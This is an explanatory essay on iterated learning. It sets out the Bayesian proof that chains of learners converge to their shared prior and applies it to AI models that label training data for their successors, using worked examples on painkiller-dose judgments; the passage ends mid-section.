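# Iterated learning chains and the convergence of transmitted judgments to learners' priors

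## What an iterated learning chain is and how AI labelers can form one

Iterated learning is learning from the output of someone who learned in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and people pass on much else in their culture the same way. The linguist Simon Kirby formally modeled the idea in 2001. In his model, a learner hears some utterances, guesses the language behind them, and produces new utterances for the next learner to learn from. A sequence of such learners is a chain, and each step is a generation. When learners learn only from their predecessor's output, what they pass on tends to change until it reflects their own biases rather than the material the chain began with.

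AI models can form a chain too. Suppose a company pays people to mark a chatbot's answers as acceptable or unacceptable. It trains a model on those labels and has the model mark the next batch of answers, because that is much cheaper. Each later model trains only on the batch its predecessor marked, then marks a batch for its own replacement. By the time the tenth model starts training, models have marked the last nine batches. The tenth model's judgments might still reflect the views of the people who marked the first batch, or they might mostly reflect what models of this sort are inclined to say.

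### The parts of a chain

Suppose two rules for judging answers differ only on questions about how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Under the strict rule, any answer that names a dose is unacceptable, while under the lenient rule, the answer is acceptable as long as the dose is right.

Each labeler in the line is a learner, and the labels it trains on are its data. The strict rule and the lenient rule are hypotheses, meaning rules it might infer from those data. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out the mathematics of such chains and describes a learner by two procedures, one for choosing a hypothesis after seeing data and one for producing data from the chosen hypothesis. A labeler carries out the first when it trains and the second when it labels a new batch.

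A batch never contains the whole rule behind it. It might hold fifty thousand answers but only two about painkiller doses, and those two are all the successor sees of its predecessor's view on doses. This limit on what passes from one generation to the next is called the bottleneck. If the batch has no painkiller answers, both rules fit it equally well, but the successor will still mark such answers one way or the other. Its inductive bias is whatever determines which way. Every learner has one, because without it a learner could not generalize beyond the cases in its data.

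Bayesian statistics gives a way to put a number on this bias. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability that a learner gives a hypothesis $h$ before seeing the data. The posterior, $P(h\mid d)$, is the probability it gives the hypothesis after taking the data $d$ into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data if $h$ were the true rule, and the denominator sums over all hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

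Say a labeler starts with a prior of 0.8 on the strict rule and 0.2 on the lenient one. Say also that labelers are a bit careless, so that one label in five goes against the rule its labeler follows. The batch contains a single painkiller answer, with the label "acceptable". A lenient predecessor would produce that label with probability 0.8 and a strict one with probability 0.2. The posterior for the lenient rule is then

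$$\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{0.8\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.8}=0.5$$

One label has moved the labeler from 20 percent to an even split, and a second "acceptable" label would move it to 80 percent. A labeler that began undecided, with 0.5 on each rule, would have reached 80 percent after the first label. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading a prior this way, as setting the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. If the batch has no painkiller answers in it, $P(d\mid h)$ is the same for both rules and cancels, so the labeler stays at its prior of 80 percent strict whatever its predecessor's rule was.

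The theory applies to people or neural networks to the extent that the conclusions they draw from data come close to those given by Bayes' rule, whether or not they explicitly calculate probabilities. A learner's prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to arrive at, including what the learner picked up earlier from other sources, so it doesn't have to be innate.

A posterior of 0.8 also does not determine which rule the labeler uses. A sampling learner adopts each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior, so it would be lenient 80% of the time, while a maximizing learner always adopts the most likely hypothesis, so it would always be lenient. Griffiths and Kalish proved the field's central theorem, that under fairly mild conditions a chain of sampling learners converges to the prior they share.

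### How a model's judgments become training data

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue text well but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gets the name right and then produces a jumble of web text. Developers fix this by training the model further on examples of questions with good answers.

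Judgments enter at the next stage, when labelers say which of two answers to the same question is better. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model, to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A judgment can therefore enter training as a label on one answer, a preference between two, or a reward model's score. The reward model is also a learner in the sense above, because it infers a rule from the labelers' choices and then produces its own judgments.

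The labelers in this procedure can also be AI models. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Mistakes made by many different people partly cancel out, but a single model's slight bias affects every label, so collecting more labels from it does not average the bias away.

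According to Lambert, AI-written text has largely replaced human writing as a source of example answers, but leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. At least one of them, Anthropic, has described a link of the chain. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to make training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that this data can be used to train future versions of Claude. The announcement gives no figure for how much of a new model's training comes from this source.

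When language models label for other models, their pretraining priors matter. A model's pretraining prior is the set of judgments it tends toward because of its pretraining, before anyone trains it to label. There is good evidence that such priors exist and survive a fair amount of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, by having them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models leaned toward words about relationships, like "love", and Llama-based ones toward words about individual achievement and freedom. The word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models showed the same split.

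The team then trained its own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference. Even with that much data, reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both.

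A prior should behave in roughly this way, dominating when there is little evidence and giving way, sometimes only partly, as evidence accumulates. But the resemblance is loose. Nobody has written down a prior for Gemma, and the prompts called for very short answers, which is a different task from judging whether a chatbot should name a dose. Christian and colleagues also studied only one generation. Their reward models learned from an existing set of preferences, and no second reward model learned from the first.

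### Fixed and inherited starting models

There are two ways to train each successor in a chain of models. With a fixed starting model, every generation starts from the same base model, and only the data carry over. With an inherited starting model, the data still carry over, but each generation also continues training from its predecessor's final weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts).

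In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two open models on their own output for ten generations, passing on up to 50,000 passages of text each time. They started each generation from the untouched base model, which let them separate the effect of the data from any gradual change in the weights. This also matches the theory of Griffiths and Kalish, who assume that all learners in a chain use the same learning procedure, which requires them to share one prior.

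That assumption fails when each labeler starts from its predecessor's model, because the prior can then change from one labeler to the next. The labeler that saw two "acceptable" labels ended at 80 percent lenient. If its successor starts from the base model, it starts at 80 percent strict again, and the original bias affects what it learns. If the successor instead starts from its predecessor's weights, and those weights preserve the posterior, it starts at 80 percent lenient, and one "unacceptable" label would bring it only to an even split. A chain of this kind might preserve the original human judgments for longer, or it might preserve a chance error from early in the chain. The theorem for a shared prior does not determine which will happen.

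Many training pipelines partly follow the inherited design. Lambert describes self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The software company Cursor used it on a coding model. The model reviewed its own attempts against a list of common bugs, inserted a hint where it found one, and was trained toward the output it gave when it could see the hint. Each round starts from the weights the previous round produced. A successor with a new pretraining run fits neither design, since its prior can differ from its predecessor's for reasons unrelated to the labels.

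### Drift toward the prior, loss of variety and random error

If the company finds that its tenth labeler disagrees with the people who marked the first batch, the cause could be drift toward the prior, loss of variety, or accumulated random error. People often confuse these.

Drift toward the prior means that judgments move in a direction set by the learners' bias. The evidence for it is that the starting point stops mattering. If the company ran many chains from strict labels and many more from lenient ones, the share of strict labelers would end up the same in both groups, at 80 percent for the sampling learners above. A single chain need not settle anywhere. Mesoudi's tutorial chapter *Model 16* simulates learners who hear ten examples of a usage that comes in two forms and have no preference for any particular mix. One chain began with five of the ten examples in one form, and the count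 then went 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5, 0 without settling. Across 10,000 chains, every count from zero to ten was about equally common, as the learners' flat prior implies. When Mesoudi gave the learners a prior that favoured an even mix and started them at ten out of ten, the chains moved back toward the middle fairly quickly.

Loss of variety means that judgments within a generation vary less than they did in earlier generations. For example, human labelers might split 70 to 30 on an answer that later models all mark the same way. Researchers often call this model collapse, but they define the term differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions.

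Random error builds up because a finite batch always misrepresents the rule behind it a little, and the next learner copies the misrepresentation. Its sign is that chains with the same learners and the same first batch end in different places, while the average over all the chains stays where it began. Biologists and archaeologists also call this drift, though they don't have a prior in mind. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that drift occurs in any finite copying process, whether or not the copiers are also biased.

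Schaeffer and colleagues work through a case that separates the last two. Each round fits a new bell curve to points drawn from the previous curve, always using the same number of points. The width of the curve shrinks toward zero, which is loss of variety. Its centre wanders at random, and its expected squared distance from the original centre grows without limit. This wandering drives the total error, though a reader who saw only the total might attribute it to the shrinking. No step introduces a bias toward any particular centre, so none of this is drift toward a prior.

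Drift toward the prior is hard to distinguish from loss of variety when learners are biased toward uniformity. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which adults learned a small artificial language from one another. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. In that case, drift toward the prior reduced variety. In Mesoudi's simulation with a flat prior, it increases variety among the chains, which all begin at five out of ten and spread out until every count is equally likely. Measuring variety alone therefore can't show whether labelers are drifting toward their pretraining prior. Testing for that drift requires chains with different starting labels, and preferably different base models.

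AI systems that label training data for their successors might drift toward the judgments their pretraining favours. The evidence on this comes from a proof, which holds for Bayesian learners under stated conditions, and from experiments. Psychologists have run chains of people since Frederic Bartlett's work of 1932, and researchers have more recently run chains of language models. Applying these results to labeling inside AI companies requires an argument by analogy, whose strength depends on how closely the companies' pipelines resemble the chains in the proof and the experiments.

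## The proof that a chain of Bayesian learners ends at their prior

When a chain of sampling learners converges to their shared prior, the probability that a learner adopts a hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, gave a short proof of convergence, and their 2007 article gave a fuller one. The long-run probabilities do not depend on the data that started the chain, the size of the batches, or which hypothesis is true.

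*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) illustrates the result with Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages. A Quenya speaker spends a year teaching the language to an English speaker, who then teaches another English speaker, and so on. After enough rounds, teachers and pupils are speaking plain English.

### From one learner's hypothesis to the next

A learner never sees its predecessor's hypothesis, only a batch of data produced from it. To find the probability that a learner adopts hypothesis $h'$ when its predecessor held $h$, we have to consider every batch the predecessor might have produced. For each batch $d$, we multiply the probability that the predecessor produces it by the probability that the learner adopts $h'$ after seeing it. Adding up these products gives the transition probability:

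$$Q(h'\mid h)=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\,P(d\mid h)$$

The learner has no other source of information, so once we know its predecessor's hypothesis, nothing earlier in the chain helps to predict the learner's hypothesis. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a Markov chain. The successive positions of a counter in a simple board game are another example, since the next square depends only on the current square and the dice.

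A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over a Markov chain's states that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. A chain with finitely many states is called ergodic if it can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle through its states with a fixed period. An ergodic chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point. To prove the theorem, it is therefore enough to show that the chain is ergodic and that the prior is a stationary distribution.

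### The derivation

Suppose learner $n-1$ holds each hypothesis $h$ with its prior probability, $P(h)$. We want to show that the same is true of learner $n$. The probability that learner $n$ adopts some hypothesis $h'$ is a sum over all the hypotheses its predecessor might have held:

$$P(h_n=h')=\sum_h Q(h'\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Now write out the transition probability:

$$P(h_n=h')=\sum_h\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\,P(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

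We can add the terms in any order. The factor $P(h'\mid d)$ does not depend on the predecessor's hypothesis, so it can move outside the sum over $h$:

$$P(h_n=h')=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\sum_h P(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

The inner sum is the overall probability of batch $d$ when the hypothesis behind it comes from the prior. It is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. Call it $P(d)$:

$$P(h_n=h')=\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\,P(d)$$

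Next, replace the posterior with its value under Bayes' rule:

$$P(h_n=h')=\sum_d \frac{P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d)}\,P(d)$$

The two copies of $P(d)$ cancel, and $P(h')$ is the same for every batch, so it can move to the front:

$$P(h_n=h')=P(h')\sum_d P(d\mid h')=P(h')$$

The last sum equals one because a learner that holds $h'$ must produce some batch. The probability that learner $n$ holds $h'$ is therefore the prior probability of $h'$.

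The proof depends on the two $P(d)$ terms cancelling. One is how often batch $d$ actually occurs, and the other is how often the learner expects it to occur. They are equal here because the learner is right that its predecessor's hypothesis follows the prior, and right about how the predecessor produces data. If the learner is wrong about either, the terms no longer cancel.

Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result informally. The starting data are a single piece of information, whose effect weakens as it passes through more learners, while the prior affects the result again in every generation. The prior is the only distribution that this repeated influence leaves unchanged.

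### The same result for the data

The batches also form a Markov chain, and a nearly identical calculation gives its stationary distribution. In the long run, batch $d$ appears with probability $P(d)$, the quantity that cancelled above. This is the probability of producing $d$ by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and labeling a batch according to it.

This version covers some learners that never choose a single hypothesis. A labeler might weight each hypothesis's predictions by its posterior probability and draw the whole batch from the combined prediction. The probability of going from one batch to the next is then the same as for a learner that samples one hypothesis, so the batches converge to the same distribution.

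Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that such a chain is a form of Gibbs sampling, a procedure statisticians already used to draw two linked quantities at random when drawing both at once is difficult. Gibbs sampling draws the first quantity given the current value of the second, then draws the second given the new value of the first, and keeps alternating. After enough rounds, the pairs behave like draws from the joint distribution. In a chain of learners, the two quantities are the hypothesis and the data. Learning draws a hypothesis given the data, and labeling draws data given the hypothesis. Statisticians had already shown that under Gibbs sampling the distance to the final distribution shrinks geometrically, by at least some fixed proportion per round, so the same is true of the chain.

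### Two rules and one label

In a second version of the painkiller example, the prior is still 0.8 for the strict rule and 0.2 for the lenient one, but the labelers are more careful, so each label fits the labeler's rule with probability 0.9. Each labeler passes on one label, for an answer that gives a correct dose.

If the label is "unacceptable", the posterior for the strict rule is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9}{0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1}=0.973$$

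If the label is "acceptable", it is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9}=0.308$$

A lenient labeler writes "unacceptable" with probability 0.1 and "acceptable" with probability 0.9. Its successor is therefore strict with probability $0.1\times 0.973+0.9\times 0.308$, or 0.374. By the same calculation, a strict labeler's successor is lenient with probability 0.094.

Let $p_n$ be the probability that labeler $n$ is lenient. It can be lenient because its predecessor was and the rule survived, or because its predecessor was strict and the rule changed:

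$$p_{n}=(1-0.374)\,p_{n-1}+0.094\,(1-p_{n-1})$$

Collecting terms, and using unrounded values, gives

$$p_{n}-0.2=0.532\,(p_{n-1}-0.2)$$

Each generation thus leaves 53.2 percent of the previous generation's distance from the prior. The number 0.532 is one minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. It is also the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, whose first eigenvalue is always 1. In chains with more than two hypotheses, the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value likewise sets the long-run speed of convergence. The closer that absolute value is to 1, the more slowly the chain converges.

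Suppose the person who supplied the first label was lenient. The first model is then lenient with probability 0.63, the second with probability 0.43 and the third with probability 0.32. By the tenth model the probability is 0.20, the same as it would be if that person had been strict.

With three labels per generation, the end point is the same, but the second eigenvalue rises to 0.867. The remaining distance now takes about five generations to halve, instead of about one. The table shows the probability that a labeler is lenient.

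| Generation | One label, lenient start | One label, strict start | Three labels, lenient start | Three labels, strict start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

### Why more data delays convergence but does not redirect it

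Giving each learner better evidence about its predecessor's rule does not help the original rule in the end. Imagine 1,000 separate chains that have reached the stationary distribution, so that 800 labelers are strict and 200 are lenient. With one label per generation, about 75 chains switch from strict to lenient at each step, and about 75 switch the other way. With three labels, about 21 switch each way. More labels make both kinds of switch rarer by the same factor, so the split stays at 800 to 200.

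The traffic balances for any pair of hypotheses. The share of chains that go from $h$ to $h'$ in one step is

$$P(h)\,Q(h'\mid h)=\sum_d \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)\;P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}{P(d)}$$

Swapping $h$ and $h'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the same share moves in the opposite direction. Changing the batch size can change this share, but it stays equal in both directions.

Convergence can be very slow, though. With ten labels per generation in the painkiller example, the chain takes about 290 generations to close half the remaining distance to the prior. If the first labels came from a lenient person, the tenth model would still be lenient with probability 0.98. The theorem would still hold, but the company running the chain would probably never notice the convergence. Chazelle and Wang prove more generally that the chance of switching between two hypotheses that predict different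 data falls at least exponentially as the batch grows.

The speed of the drift to the prior depends on the number of labels relevant to the question. If the other answers give no hint about doses, the earlier batch of fifty thousand answers contains only two useful labels on painkiller doses. The judgment on doses then moves half the remaining distance to the prior in about two and a half generations. So judgments on rare topics could drift to the prior within a few generations while judgments on common topics barely move.

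Cleaner labels slow the drift too. If a single label fits the labeler's rule with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the halving time rises from about one generation to about eleven. Lambert's rule of thumb was that AI labels have low noise, which by itself would slow the drift in a chain of AI labelers. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and if a model makes the same mistake on every similar answer, ten of its labels could carry little more information than one.

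The delay is milder when the judgment is a matter of degree, such as how harmful an answer is on a numerical scale. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information Transmitted*, analyzed learners who estimate an average from $m$ observations. They assumed bell curves for both the prior and the observations. Each generation multiplies the expected distance from the prior's average by

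$$c=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{m\,\sigma_0^2}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single observations and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior. If the two are equal, the distance halves in one generation when each learner sees one observation, in about seven when each sees ten, and in about seventy when each sees a hundred. The halving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations per generation. A learner can shift a number slightly toward its bias, but it can only keep or abandon a rule.

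Griffiths and colleagues also ran chains that started with a relationship that went against people's usual bias. With four examples per generation, all five chains switched to the favoured relationship within ten generations. With forty examples per generation, only two chains in five switched within eleven generations, whether the forty were all different or were four examples repeated ten times.

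Real languages involve many choices at once, and *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* (Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein, 2014) examines how long they all take to lose an ancestor's influence. If two languages resemble each other, the cause could be a bias that all learners share or a common ancestor whose influence has not yet worn off. Similarly, if the tenth labeler in a chain agrees with the people who marked the first batch, the cause could be a shared bias or the remaining influence of those first labels.

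In the analysis, a language is described by $n$ yes-or-no settings or by a ranking of $n$ constraints, and convergence takes on the order of $n\log n$ generations. This is surprisingly quick, since going from 10 settings to 20 raises the number of possible languages from about a thousand to about a million but multiplies $n\log n$ by only 2.6. An earlier conference paper, *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2009), reported the same bound and confirmed it with simulations. The bound describes how convergence time grows with $n$, but does not by itself give the number of generations for a particular chain. Rafferty and colleagues also found that convergence generally took longer as they made their model more realistic.

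### A single chain keeps changing

The theorem describes the probability of each hypothesis, and a chain can keep switching between hypotheses after those probabilities converge, rather than settling on the most probable one. In the one-label example, a run of strict labelers lasts about eleven generations on average, and a run of lenient ones about three. With three labels, the runs last about 38 and 9 generations. In both cases, 80 percent of the labelers are strict over the long run. In *Simulating Language 8*, a university lecture, Kirby likewise explains that languages keep changing after the chain reaches its stationary distribution, though the probability of seeing each one stays fixed.

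Griffiths and Kalish simulated this with 260 languages, each of which matched four meanings to four utterances. Four of the languages were compositional, so each part of an utterance stood for part of its meaning. The other 256 were holistic, with an arbitrary utterance for each meaning. When the prior gave the compositional languages half the total probability, learners spoke one of them about half the time, whether they saw one, three or ten examples. With ten examples, a single language could last for hundreds of generations before another replaced it. When the prior gave the compositional languages only one percent of the probability, they almost disappeared.

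A company that saw its labelers change from lenient to strict would therefore learn little about their prior from that one change, and a later return to leniency would not refute the theorem. It could learn more from many unrelated questions. If the same prior of 0.8 applied separately to several hundred topics, a labeler late in the chain should be strict on about 80 percent of them, though chance would determine which ones.

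### What the proof assumes

In the encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) writes that the outcome matches the prior exactly "in some restricted cases". Griffiths and Kalish list most of the restrictions themselves, and each one corresponds to something about how a company trains its labelers.

The proof requires all learners to consider the same hypotheses and give them the same prior probabilities. A chain of labelers with a fixed starting model meets this condition, but a chain in which each model starts from the previous one or is pretrained anew may not. Smith calls the effect of differing biases an open question, which the next section covers. Every relevant hypothesis also needs a prior above zero. If the people who labeled the first batch followed a rule that the model cannot represent, the rule is lost after one generation.

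Learners must also use the same procedures for learning and for producing data. A labeling company would have to keep its training method, mix of questions and batch size unchanged. Chazelle and Wang show that convergence to the prior depends on the fixed batch size. If batches grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the generation number, the original hypothesis can survive indefinitely. For the painkiller example with a lenient start, their formula gives 29 labels in the first generation, 44 in the tenth and 58 in the hundredth. Each labeler in an endless chain would then be lenient with probability at least 0.9, although the prior favours the strict rule four to one. Batches of these sizes guarantee that probability, but smaller ones might also be enough.

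*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies a parallel case, models trained on their own output. It treats repeated training as a random walk in which the size of each step depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, a model would match its predecessor exactly and the walk would stop.

The proof requires each learner to learn only from its predecessor's data. A labeler therefore can't use fresh human labels, batches from earlier generations, or any check on whether the recommended dose harmed anyone. Evidence from outside the chain can change where it ends, as a later section explains. Having one teacher per generation is less essential, because Griffiths and Kalish show that in a very large population where each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member, the share of people who hold each hypothesis also converges to the prior.

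The proof assumes that each learner knows how its data were produced. In the painkiller example, the learner has to treat labels as 90 percent reliable, which is their true reliability. If it treats them as 99 percent reliable, it gives too much weight to its predecessor's mistakes, and the chain ends up strict 58 percent of the time instead of 80. If it treats them as only 60 percent reliable, the chain ends up strict 83 percent of the time. A network trained until it reproduces every label it was given, including the mistaken ones, behaves much like a learner that treats its labels as nearly perfect. The proof's assumption may well fail in practice, and when it does, the chain can still end up in a place that doesn't depend on where it started but differs from the prior.

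The proof requires learners to sample a rule from their posterior, and the next section shows how much changes if they choose the most probable rule instead. It is not obvious whether sampling or maximizing better describes a neural network. Even if training runs on the same batch produce different rules, the network is a sampling learner only if each rule appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

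Finally, no hypothesis or group of hypotheses may trap the chain. In the painkiller example, labelers occasionally give a wrong label, so the chain can always move from one rule to the other. If labelers never made mistakes, and every batch included an answer on which the two rules disagree, each labeler would identify the previous labeler's rule with certainty. The second eigenvalue would be 1, and the chain would keep whichever rule it started with. The prior would still be a stationary distribution, but the chain would not approach it. Griffiths and Kalish show that for two rules, some noise or some overlap between the rules is enough to prevent the chain from getting trapped.

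Language models can fall into such traps. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told models how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked them to predict the number in 100 flips. They then used the predicted proportion to generate the next ten flips. A model that repeats the proportion it sees gets stuck as soon as all ten flips agree, and whether it gets stuck on heads or tails depends on the starting count. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like this. Two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B reached much the same distribution from every start. On a second task, predicting how long a man of a given age would live, the final distribution did not depend on the start for any model tested. A model can therefore get stuck on one question but not on another. These models were only prompted, though, not trained on their predecessors' labels.

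## What changes when learners pick the likeliest answer or hold different priors

The theorem assumes that every learner samples from its posterior and that all learners share one prior. A chain of AI labelers could break the first assumption if training made each model choose the most probable rule every time, or the second if the company switched to another base model halfway through. The rules learned in such a chain can still become independent of the first batch, but their distribution will usually differ from the prior.

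Griffiths and Kalish point out that maximizing gives a learner the best chance of matching its predecessor's hypothesis, so it makes sense when the aim is faithful copying. They add that gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, can be interpreted as a form of maximizing.

### When the data can overturn the prior

In the painkiller example, the prior for the strict rule was 0.8, and each generation received one label that was right 90 percent of the time. After the label "acceptable", the posterior for the strict rule was 0.308. A sampling learner would adopt the strict rule about three times in ten, but a maximizing learner would always adopt the lenient rule, because 0.308 is less than half. In this example, the maximizing learner adopts whichever rule the label points to, so its prior makes no difference.

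A strict labeler's successor is then lenient only if the label was wrong, which happens with probability 0.1. A lenient labeler's successor is strict with the same probability. With two rules, the long-run share of one rule is the probability of switching to it divided by the sum of the two switching probabilities. The strict share is therefore 0.1/0.2, or half, compared with 80 percent in a sampling chain.

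Now suppose each label is right only 70 percent of the time. After the label "acceptable", the posterior for the strict rule is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=0.632$$

This is still above half, so the learner is strict whatever the label. Every labeler from the first one on is therefore strict.

With three such labels per generation, the chain can move again, though only just. Two "acceptable" labels against one are too weak to outweigh the prior, but three out of three are enough. A lenient labeler produces three "acceptable" labels with probability $0.7^3$, or 0.343, so its successor is strict with probability 0.657. A strict labeler produces them by mistake with probability $0.3^3$, or 0.027. The long-run share of strict labelers is

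$$\frac{0.657}{0.657+0.027}=0.96$$

The table gives the long-run share of strict labelers in chains of maximizing learners. For sampling learners, every entry would be 0.80.

| Labels per generation | Each label right 90% of the time | Each label right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The results vary irregularly with the number of labels because the prior affects a learner's choice only when the labels are tied. A learner who sees one label that is right 90 percent of the time always follows it, and a learner who sees three follows the majority. Two labels can disagree, and the learner then always picks the strict rule, which has the higher prior. A second label therefore makes the prior matter more. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, found the same effect with three hypotheses, whose priors were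 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When each maximizing learner saw one piece of data, the chain spent a third of its time on each hypothesis. When each saw two, the shares were about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

Maximizing chains have no general formula as simple as the original theorem. Griffiths and Kalish show that such a chain is a special case of stochastic EM, a statistical algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables. Results about that algorithm suggest that the chain will cluster around the hypothesis with the highest prior, and will stray from it more when learners switch hypotheses more often. This is only a rough guide, since the even splits in the table don't fit it.

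### How a weak bias becomes a near-universal outcome

In these examples every batch contained a label that bore on the question. Many real batches would not. Griffiths and Kalish allow for this in their two-language example, where the two languages agree about some objects, so that what a speaker says about them does not reveal which language it is. Let $s$ be the probability that a learner's one label fits both rules equally well, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that a label is wrong. As long as an informative label can overturn the prior, the long-run share of the favoured rule is

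$$\frac{s+(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\,\varepsilon}$$

The prior does not appear in this formula and only determines which rule is favoured. If one label in ten is wrong and half the batches are uninformative, the favoured rule's share is 92 percent, whether its prior is 0.51 or 0.89. If nine batches in ten are uninformative, the share rises to 99 percent. In both cases, a chain of sampling learners with a prior of 0.51 would adopt the favoured rule 51 percent of the time.

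A maximizing learner with no useful data always adopts the rule it prefers, however slight the preference, so a preference of 51 to 49 has the same effect as one of 89 to 11. Wrong labels push learners toward either rule equally often, so they can't offset this bias.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used this effect to argue that strong regularities in human languages need not come from strong inborn biases. In their model, a language assigns each of several meanings to one of several classes, much as a language might assign each verb a way of forming the past tense. A language is fully regular if all its meanings belong to the same class. Learners slightly prefer regular languages, see a few examples with occasional mistakes, and adopt the most probable language.

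In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths give the probabilities for four verbs and four classes, which allow 256 languages. Their learners' prior makes a fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as one in which every verb belongs to a different class. The four fully regular languages together have 2.3 percent of the prior, and they would have the same share in a sampling chain. With maximizing learners, their share is 58 percent when each learner sees ten examples, 70 percent with six and 84 percent with three.

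In a language that is regular except for one verb, a batch of three examples omits the irregular verb 42 percent of the time. The next learner then assumes the regular form, because it is slightly more probable. A batch of ten examples omits the verb only 6 percent of the time, so the exception lasts longer. A fully regular language has no exceptions to lose, and a learner departs from it only after a predecessor makes a mistake.

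*Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Smith and Kirby, 2008) compares both kinds of learner in a smaller version with three verbs and three classes. The table shows the combined share of the three fully regular languages.

| Learners' bias toward regularity | Share in the prior | Sampling chain | Maximizing chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11% | 11% |
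| Weak | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| Strong | 30% | 30% | 75% |

The weak bias makes the prior barely different from one with no bias, yet it produces the same result as the strong bias. Some bias is still necessary, since learners with a flat prior show no preference for regular languages after any number of generations. In his lecture, Kirby says that very weak biases are enough to explain strong universals "if (and only if)" learners pick the best hypothesis. A linguist therefore cannot infer a strong constraint in the mind from a universal, a point that *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* also makes. For the same reason, a company that found all its late labelers to be strict could not conclude that their pretraining had strongly favoured strictness.

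Exceptions can survive if they come up often. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the common ones were more often irregular. In English, the ten most common verbs also all have irregular past tenses. A company's labelers might keep an exception for painkillers if users asked about them every day, but lose a similar one for a drug that seldom came up.

### Labels taken as a model's most probable answer

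A labeling company can introduce maximizing at two points. Training can select the most probable rule, as in the examples above, and the company can also record only the label to which the model gives the highest probability. For example, a language model might give "unacceptable" 60 percent and "acceptable" 40 percent. If the company always records the more probable label, a hundred similar answers all get the label "unacceptable", and the next model's training data doesn't show that "acceptable" had a 40 percent probability each time.

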